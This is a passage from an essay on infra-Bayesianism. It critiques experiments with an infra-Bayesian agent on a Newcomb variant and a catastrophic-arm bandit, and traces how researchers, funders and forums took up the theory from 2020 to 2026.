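In the agent's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing and nothing otherwise. Let *p* be the probability with which the agent's policy one-boxes, and let α be the predictor's accuracy, from 0.5 for pure guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. The predictor reads the policy and fills the opaque box with probability

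*q* = α*p* + (1 − α)(1 − *p*)

The agent receives the contents of the opaque box in any case, and another $1 when it two-boxes. Its expected reward is therefore

10*q* + (1 − *p*) = 11 − 10α + (20α − 11)*p*

If α is above 0.55, the reward rises with *p*, so the best policy is always to one-box, for an average of 10α dollars. Below 0.55, the best policy is always to two-box, for an average of 11 − 10α dollars. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns $5.50. In simulations of 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at each accuracy.

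The agent had nothing to learn, because its world model already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Each policy therefore led to a single known distribution of rewards, so the maximin rule had no effect and the agent did not need the Nirvana trick. Any agent that scores whole policies with the formula above would make the same choices.

Aryal and colleagues claim that their agent outperforms classical decision theories on this problem. It does outperform causal decision theory, which two-boxes however accurate the predictor is. They accept that evidential decision theory also one-boxes, but argue that it does so for the wrong reason and can fail in similar problems because it misrepresents what causes what. They also report that their agent behaves optimally in a coordination game and in an asymmetric version of the game in which Death predicts which city the agent will visit.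 In some of these games the optimal policy is random, and the agent can select such a policy from its list. The learners that Bell and colleagues studied could not settle on a random policy in the Death example.

The result would change if the agent had Knightian uncertainty about the predictor's accuracy, α, over the whole range from 0.5 to 1. One-boxing would then guarantee only $5, because the predictor may be guessing, and two-boxing would guarantee only $1, because the predictor may be perfect. Choosing by a fair coin earns $5.50 at every accuracy, so the maximin rule selects the coin. Against a perfect predictor, this is little more than half of what one-boxing would earn. Experience would not help the agent, because a predictor facing a policy with *p* = 1/2 fills the box half the time whether it is perfect or guessing.

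An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid this outcome with a suitable prior over accuracies. With a uniform prior, for instance, the average accuracy is 0.75 and the agent one-boxes. The experiment gives the agent the correct model at the start, so it does not test whether the agent could learn to one-box over repeated games, which was Kosoy's criterion.

### A bandit with a catastrophic arm

The last experiment does involve learning. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world, there is nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the arm that gives a reward of 1 more often also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm gives a reward of 1 more often and Knightian uncertainty for whether the world is safe or risky. The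 Bayesian agents it is compared with assign a probability to the world being risky. Some are greedy and always take the arm with the higher expected reward. Others use Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Bayesian's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
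| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 |

The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the dangerous arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. On average, a pull of that arm is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 and a pull of the other is worth 0.3, so each pull of the dangerous arm adds 9.6 to the regret. A median regret of 9.6 therefore corresponds to one such pull, which the agent may make before it knows which arm is dangerous. The greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior pulls the dangerous arm a median of about 63 times, typically continuing until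 the first catastrophe reveals the danger.

A greedy Bayesian who gives a risky world probability *r* values the better-paying arm at 0.7 − 10*r*, so it prefers the other arm, worth 0.3, when *r* is above 0.04. The Bayesian therefore does badly only if it starts by giving the risky world a probability below about 4%, when the world is in fact risky 99% of the time. A Bayesian that started with even odds would be just as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent.

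The infra-Bayesian agent does have one advantage in the experiment, because it is safe without any estimate of how common risky worlds are. A designer who has no such estimate might reasonably want that. But the designer still has to include the risky worlds among the agent's hypotheses, and a designer who does so can also protect a Bayesian agent by giving those worlds a weight of 5% or more.

This caution increases regret when most worlds are safe. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 corresponds to taking the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100. The greedy Bayesian's median is 0.4, or one such round. These medians exaggerate the difference because they leave out the rare risky worlds, where the Bayesian's expected loss is about 600. If 1% of worlds are risky, the Bayesian's average regret should be around 7, against about 39 for the infra-Bayesian. The infra-Bayesian agent also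 cannot learn that it is in a safe world, because it avoids the only arm that could show this. Matolcsi's example of an agent with Knightian uncertainty about a deadly action has the same structure.

This environment contains no trap in the sense used in learning theory, although Aryal and colleagues call it a "trap bandit". After losing 1,000, the agent faces the same two arms and can keep earning rewards, as the misinformed Bayesian does once it has learned from its losses. The experiment is therefore not relevant to the problem of irreversible harm.

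### What a stronger experiment would need

To support the claim in the title, the experimenters would have to test the agent against stronger alternatives, such as Bayesian agents with broad priors, adversarial bandit algorithms, and methods for robust Markov decision processes. They would also have to vary the true share of risky worlds between 1% and 99%, and report average as well as median regret, to show where worst-case reasoning starts to help.

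None of the four experiments requires the agent to learn which of several credal sets is true, the task where the theory's promised benefits are greatest. Kosoy's traffic-light problem would be a suitable test. Her theorem implies that the agent's average shortfall from the guaranteed reward should shrink towards zero as the days pass. A simulation could compare the agent's results with those of a Bayesian agent that must assign probabilities to how the leisure traffic divides between beach and cinema. In a second test, based on Newcomb's problem, the agent would start without knowing whether there is a predictor or how accurate it is, and would play many rounds alongside a standard learner.

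Recent theory may make such experiments more practical. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Pathak, 2026) describes work with Kosoy on robust bandits, her newer name for problems of this kind. Pathak and Kosoy identified a class of these problems that an agent can learn from few observations and with a feasible amount of computation. Earlier work had shown only that few observations were enough. Pathak and Kosoy also proved that most ways of widening the class make the problem NP-hard, which means no efficient algorithm exists for it unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

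Problems with several steps would require a different way of choosing policies. With two actions, two possible observations after each, and only five decisions in a row, there are already 2^31 deterministic policies, about two billion, which is too many for the agent to score one by one. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers the simplest such problems, called supra-MDPs, in which the agent always knows the current state and a credal set for each state and action limits what the next state may be. It also includes an algorithm for finding the best policy over a fixed number of steps. Aryal and colleagues say that some of their follow-up work is already under way, and name multi-step decisions as a priority. Their agent still cannot handle continuous states or large sets of hypotheses, or use function approximation, in which models such as neural networks estimate values that are too numerous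 to store.

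## Who has taken it up, 2020–2026

The 2026 implementation has fifteen authors, whereas by Matolcsi's account basically two people worked on the theory in its first few years. The number of researchers has clearly grown, but the implementation came out of SPAR's three-month program, and it is unclear how many will continue. Votes, explanations, training projects, grants and publications together show more fully who has taken an interest, though none of them measures acceptance directly.

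### The first readers

Diffractor and Kosoy recount that the sequence "Infra-Bayesianism" began as a plan for one short article, in which Diffractor would collect Kosoy's scattered posts. The mathematics didn't work, but Kosoy then found a more general theory that did, and after five months they had a sequence.

Few readers seem to have followed the posts to the end. On LessWrong's topic page, *Infra-Bayesianism*, the 2020 introduction has 111 points and 62 comments, the article on the basic mathematics has 41 and 20, and the one on decision theory has 22 and 7. Diffractor put the proofs in five separate posts, none of which has a comment. Readers can vote for an introduction after only skimming it, so points are weak evidence of understanding. The lack of comments suggests that hardly anyone discussed the proofs in public, although some readers may have checked them privately.

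Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, published an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in January 2021. He found the original articles very dense, which he blamed on the complexity of the theory and on unstated links to earlier research. He wasn't sure he understood every result, and he described going back and forth between twenty Wikipedia pages on measure theory and functional analysis. His explanation assumes only finitely many outcomes, which makes each a-measure a short list of numbers whose value can be calculated with school algebra.

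Shimi also listed three assumptions that a reader has to share to find the work worthwhile. The first is that experiments alone cannot show that an AI is aligned, which he thought nearly all alignment researchers accepted. The second is that the missing guarantees must come from a mathematical theory. He called this a major source of disagreement, because some researchers would welcome such guarantees but doubt that they are possible. The third is that the theory should be about reinforcement learning. Shimi was sympathetic to the work, but five months after the first articles he expected some colleagues to stay away for reasons other than the difficulty of the mathematics.

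Rohin Shah, who summarized new alignment research in his *Alignment Newsletter*, wrote about infra-Bayesianism only after hearing Kosoy's interview on the AXRP podcast in March 2021. He said the interview had finally let him understand the sequence well enough to do so. He called the theory "pretty cool" and thought it made significant progress on the problem of agents that are part of their own environment, but added that he did not understand it very well yet.

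Kosoy corrected Shah on two points. He had presented decision-making under Knightian uncertainty as the theory's contribution, and she replied that this already existed and that the contribution was to combine it with reinforcement learning. She also pointed out that an environment can be too complex to model even if a clean boundary separates it from the agent. Shah accepted the first correction and said he had left out the second point to keep the summary simple. After a further exchange about what a set of a-measures, the theory's central object, implies about reality, he concluded that they agreed on the mathematics but that he was still confused about the philosophy. His assessment was favorable, but he had relied on the authors' spoken explanation.

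LessWrong also holds an annual review, in which members reassess older posts and choose about fifty to feature. The 2020 introduction has two reviews and the 2021 article on physicalism has one. Diffractor wrote one of the introduction's reviews, endorsing it again and reporting that the Nirvana trick had gone from a "weird hack" to something that follows directly from a more elegant version of the mathematics. Diffractor is an author of the introduction, so this endorsement is not evidence of acceptance. In the more informative discussion below the review, someone compiling a curriculum asked for a more polished text, and Diffractor offered a set of exercises instead. Diffractor needed people to work through all of them to find out which were too hard, and had received little feedback.

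### Seven years' worth of introductions in five

In March 2022 Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, advertised for someone to write new explanations of the theory and help with a textbook. Applicants had to understand all the mathematics, mainly topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis. Demski thought the theory very promising because it can limit the losses from an agent's bad decisions, whereas Garrabrant induction limits only errors of prediction.

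Several people had told Demski that they "bounced off" the existing articles, and he was tempted to conclude that nearly everybody did. He had worked carefully through the first three and returned to his notes more than once, but still could not confidently apply the ideas in his own research. His difficulty is striking because he had the background, the interest and contact with the authors.

The advertisement has 130 points, more than the 2020 introduction or the 2021 article on physicalism. One reader replied that they had given up after the first four articles and still couldn't say in words what an inframeasure was. Another participant explained that the theory provides a good update rule for sets of distributions, but had forgotten why updating each distribution separately fails. Kosoy then added that Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 article already contains an equivalent form of the correct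 rule. She now said the main novelty was the combination with reinforcement learning and its consequences, such as physicalism. This is a more modest claim than the founders made in 2020, which means that even people promoting the theory were unsure which part of it was new.

A commenter with a background in mathematics had also tried to learn the theory and given up. This reader had become less excited about rigorous mathematical work on alignment, and could not tell whether the theory was worth the time without already knowing what it was about. Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, shared the advertisement on a forum for category theorists. Rogers was "not personally invested" but hoped to learn the theory eventually, and thought that category theorists might be able to find flaws in its abstractions.

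When someone later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire who then produced something, the answer was yes. Other people wrote introductions on their own initiative. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* (2022) covers part of the theory with pictures and high-school mathematics. It calls engaging with Kosoy's work "a rite of passage" in AI safety, and warns that complexity is not in itself a sign of quality. Thomas Larsen wrote about realizability and decision theory in the same month. In September, Diffractor, Parker and Garrod (2022) released the first exercises, *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, for readers who want to develop their own proofs. A series of videos for beginners followed three weeks later.

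In March 2023 John Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory, and others added $980. No entry did exactly what he had asked for. He gave three quarters of the money, $1,110, to Matolcsi for a non-technical introduction. Wentworth considered it the best conceptual explanation so far and the only one that did not follow the founders' presentation. Matolcsi had published his mostly critical review two months earlier. Rapoport posted a rewritten account of about 12,000 words that August.

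| Date | Introduction | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Shimi's explanation | 61 | 0 |
| March 2021 | Kosoy's first interview with Filan | 35 | 12 |
| May 2022 | *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* | 41 | 3 |
| May 2022 | Larsen's explanation | 42 | 9 |
| September 2022 | Exercises by Diffractor and colleagues | 62 | 10 |
| September 2022 | Videos for beginners | 140 | 6 |
| April 2023 | Matolcsi's non-technical introduction | 66 | 14 |
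| August 2023 | Rapoport's rewritten account | 29 | 22 |
| May 2025 | *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* | 57 | 3 |

The videos for beginners have more points than anything the founders wrote about infra-Bayesianism itself, apart from Kosoy's 2023 overview of her whole agenda, which has 144. Many people apparently wanted to understand the theory and hoped for an easier introduction. The last entry in the table is the first part of Gelb's sequence. The later parts have between 16 and 41 points, and the final part has the fewest. Interest therefore fell after the first part, as it had in 2020, even though the text was clearer. The fall was less steep this time, but the numbers are too small to prove much.

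### Recruits

In early 2023, Matolcsi passed on Kosoy's estimate that only three people fully understood the founding articles. Matolcsi said he was not one of them, and a commenter assumed that two of the three were Kosoy and Diffractor. The estimate covers only those articles, which are long and difficult. A researcher can work with credal sets without mastering the articles, and Kosoy's later theorems don't use a-measures. More than three people can therefore use some part of the theory, and their number has almost certainly grown since.

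Kosoy has been looking for collaborators since at least April 2022, when she advertised for a mathematician. In September 2022 she announced a prize and a fast track into alignment research at ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit where she directs AI research. In October 2023 she advertised a track on the foundations of agency at MATS (formerly SERI MATS), and in February 2025 she asked who would be interested in a mentorship program for her agenda.

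The MATS stream produced original research as well as Matolcsi's criticism. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* (2023), for example, tried to develop Kosoy's idea of a formal language for writing down infra-Bayesian hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian counterpart to AIXI needs a way to measure the description length of a *set* of distributions, and the length of a sentence in a suitable language would provide one.

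In this language, "or" pools two beliefs and adds their mixtures, while "and" keeps only what the two beliefs have in common. But "and" is not always continuous. Suppose one belief says that a particle is exactly at point *x*, and another that it is exactly at point *y*. As *y* moves towards *x*, the beliefs grow more alike, but they have nothing in common except the empty contribution, which gives no weight to anything. When *y* reaches *x*, they are suddenly identical. The full language allows statements about other statements, and the obvious way to give these a meaning requires every operation to be continuous. The team tried several alternatives and found none that worked. A simpler version without such statements does work on finite sets, and it covers all the examples in the article. The team could not tell whether the failure was a technical problem or a sign of something deeper.

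A negative result like this is better evidence of engagement than a hundred votes, because finding that an operation is discontinuous requires having learned the theory. The same is true of the later work on quantum mechanics, whose author had posted a note on quantum logic from a MATS research sprint a year before. But Kosoy had taught or advised the researchers in both cases, so their work shows only that people can learn the theory with her help.

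Rapoport's route was somewhat more independent. A month after his rewritten account, he posted a submission to the ALTER prize, and by 2026 he was leading the SPAR stream in practical work of a kind Kosoy had advised against. He is the clearest case of a reader of the explanations becoming a researcher who then recruits others.

### Who pays for it

In his second interview in 2022, Filan introduced Kosoy as a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She now leads CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. On Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher for about a year, in addition to herself and Appel. Her application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, is undated.

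CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the year before the Manifund application. Kosoy named five sources of funding: the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, a British government body), the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, MIRI, and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them decides where it goes. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund had paid Kosoy directly. The application raised nothing, and Manifund lists it as not funded.

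The empty page on Manifund is weak evidence that donors rejected the research. Nobody commented on the application, so there is no sign that a donor studied it and decided against it. The $400,000 is stronger evidence of what funders thought, because several institutions with different staff judged the research worth supporting. But a grant shows only that a funder thought the work had a reasonable chance of being useful. ARIA's support does not show that the agency's other projects use infra-Bayesianism.

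Kosoy's plans for the new researcher also show that infra-Bayesianism, which began as the center of attention, has become one tool among several in her agenda, at least in how she presents the agenda to donors. She listed three main areas of research. One would explain how learning algorithms exploit the fact that complicated patterns are built out of simpler ones, another concerns agents that reason about their own reasoning, and the third concerns several agents learning about one another. She mentioned infra-Bayesianism only under the third, where she hopes it will avoid the grain-of-truth problem.

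### Beyond the alignment forums

*Ambiguous Online Learning*, which appears in the *Conference Program* of COLT 2026, has received the clearest recognition from outside, since the conference's reviewers had no need to care about alignment. But it is also the paper furthest from infra-Bayesianism. The reviewers were judging Kosoy's mathematics and the interest of one problem, so its acceptance isn't evidence of what learning theorists think of infra-Bayesian agents.

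Kosoy is also connected to the field through her doctoral studies at the Technion, where she is in the group of Shay Moran, a co-author of at least four other papers at the same conference. She says that her doctoral research and her work for CORAL and ALTER are the same thing. Her results can therefore reach specialists who can check them and who would probably never read a sequence on LessWrong. But these specialists may adopt a theorem without being interested in the theory of agency it was meant to serve.

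Evidence of independent use is thinner. The LessWrong topic page has almost 70 posts, but Diffractor, Kosoy and Gelb wrote or co-wrote at least 30 of them. Its most popular entry, with 600 points, is an essay by Eric Raymond on rationalism before LessWrong's founding texts, which shows how loosely people apply the label. A few people outside Kosoy's group have written posts comparing the theory with their own interests. Pablo Villalobos compared infradistributions with causal abstractions in 2022, and Cleo Nardo surveyed ways of representing uncertainty in 2024. Wyeth announced in the title of a 2025 post that he had "invented" a theory of his own and ended up with imprecise probability. Diffractor and Kosoy arrived at sets of distributions in a similar way. Wyeth's post suggests that the underlying idea attracts people who did not come to it through infra-Bayesianism.

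The nLab, a wiki used mostly by mathematicians, has an entry on *Infra-Bayesianism*, last revised in May 2023. Its few sentences describe infradistributions as a generalization of credal sets, which themselves generalize probability distributions.

### Unread or rejected

In 2022 a reader asked Eliezer Yudkowsky what he thought of infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy had said that she knew roughly what a good theory of rational agents would look like and how to build it, while Yudkowsky seemed to think that such a theory was far away. The reader could not judge her claim and believed that very few people could. Yudkowsky had often said that he found other people's alignment research unpromising, but the reader recognized that this would cover infra-Bayesianism only if he had looked at it. The question apparently went unanswered.

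The same caution applies to most of the silence about the theory. Few people who have studied it have rejected it outright. Matolcsi is the main example, and even he rejected physicalism much more firmly than the basic framework. On LessWrong, his review has 109 points, while a 2025 post called "Against Infrabayesianism" has −15, so readers there were willing to upvote criticism of the theory when they thought it was good.

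More people have decided not to study it. The reader who objected to the Nirvana trick in 2023 told Kosoy, after her long reply, that their philosophical approaches differed too much for a deep study of the theory to be worthwhile. The reader did credit infra-Bayesianism with one insight, that the usual decision theories ignore learning. This was a considered decision about how to spend time, and it does not show that the theory is wrong.

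The theory's difficulty is the best-documented reason for its small readership. Shimi, Shah and Demski, all well disposed towards the theory, reported that it was difficult. The founders made it harder to follow by changing their notation. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* explains that its notation differs from that of some other articles on the subject, and it changes one symbol from the physicalist article it otherwise follows. Readers who had mastered the a-measures of 2020 had to learn a new set of objects to read the work of 2021.

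But difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers regularly learn hard mathematics when they expect it to help them, and by 2025 a newcomer could choose among several introductions that require much less mathematics. The commenter with a mathematical background could probably have learned the theory but was not convinced it was worth the effort. Matolcsi had the training, three months and Kosoy's personal help, and still came away planning to look into other approaches first. Doubts about relevance seem to matter most to readers who could handle the mathematics.

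The two obstacles reinforce each other, because readers cannot easily judge the theory's relevance without learning it, and they have little reason to learn it without some sign that it is relevant. Kosoy's reluctance to discuss practical implementations in public removed one such sign. Few people work on theories of agency, and each has their own agenda, which leaves few of them free to assess somebody else's. When Kosoy listed the ways her plan for a third researcher could fail, the first was that CORAL might not find a suitable person.
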